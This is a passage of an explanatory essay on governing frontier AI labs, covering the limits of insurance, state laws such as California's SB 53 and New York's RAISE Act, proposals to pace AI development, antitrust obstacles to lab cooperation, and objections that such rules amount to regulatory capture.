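Some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread good practice, but others have underpriced risks to win customers, settled for box-ticking, or encouraged clients to hide information that might be used in court. An insurer of frontier labs would also have almost no past accidents on which to base premiums. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

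Insurance payouts also have a limit. An insurer whose policy pays up to $100 billion has no financial reason to distinguish between an accident that costs $100 billion and one that costs $10 trillion. Insurance is most promising for accidents that are too large for a lab to pay for but small enough for an insurer to survive.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have begun to require some of what labs used to do voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and has protected employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is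 about 13 minutes of revenue for OpenAI. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Fines of this size won't change a launch decision by themselves. The laws could have a larger effect by giving other people information. A business customer can read an incident report before signing a contract, an insurer can use an audit to set a premium, and a victim's lawyer can quote a published framework that the lab failed to follow. The laws also remove one excuse for cutting corners, because a lab that reports its incidents no longer looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet.

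### Proposals to slow down together

Reporting rules do not address the race between AI labs. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed such proposal by a lab's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asks for evaluators inside the labs, compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

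In the race model, a binding minimum level of safety would help because no team could gain by going below it. The waiting period has a similar purpose, since every lab covered by the law would lose the same two or three months. But a lab in a country without such a law could use the time to catch up, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

Labs could try to agree on such limits without waiting for a law, but competition law may stop them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways they could cooperate, including telling each other about accidents, testing each other's models and jointly promising to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. In the US, it is legally risky for competitors to agree to produce less, divide a market or exchange sensitive business information, and a joint pause looks like an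 agreement to produce less. Joint testing is much easier to defend, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025.

Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation between labs, even where the labs would win. Proposed remedies include clear guidance from regulators and a legal safe harbour, which would set conditions under which cooperation is lawful. A good reason to keep those conditions narrow is that companies allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model could also agree to delay an expensive one, leaving customers to pay higher prices and get less in return.

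On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Felstead had feared. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public support for the same policy is weak evidence of a secret deal, and companies may generally ask the government for regulation together. But even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise silence. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the responding antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

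David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's November plan for a different reason, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that takes in $40 billion, but 20% at one that takes in $100 million. Large labs could ask for such rules knowing that they would hurt small rivals most.

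The objection is strongest against rules with high fixed costs that apply to everyone. New York's revenue threshold largely avoids this problem by exempting small developers. Amodei's waiting period would also restrict the leading labs first, since only a lab with a much stronger model would have to wait. A government power to block training is more open to abuse, because officials could use it to help a company they favour. Anthropic may well benefit from some of what Amodei proposes, which is a reason to look closely at whom each rule burdens, but a rule that benefits a company can also make the public safer.
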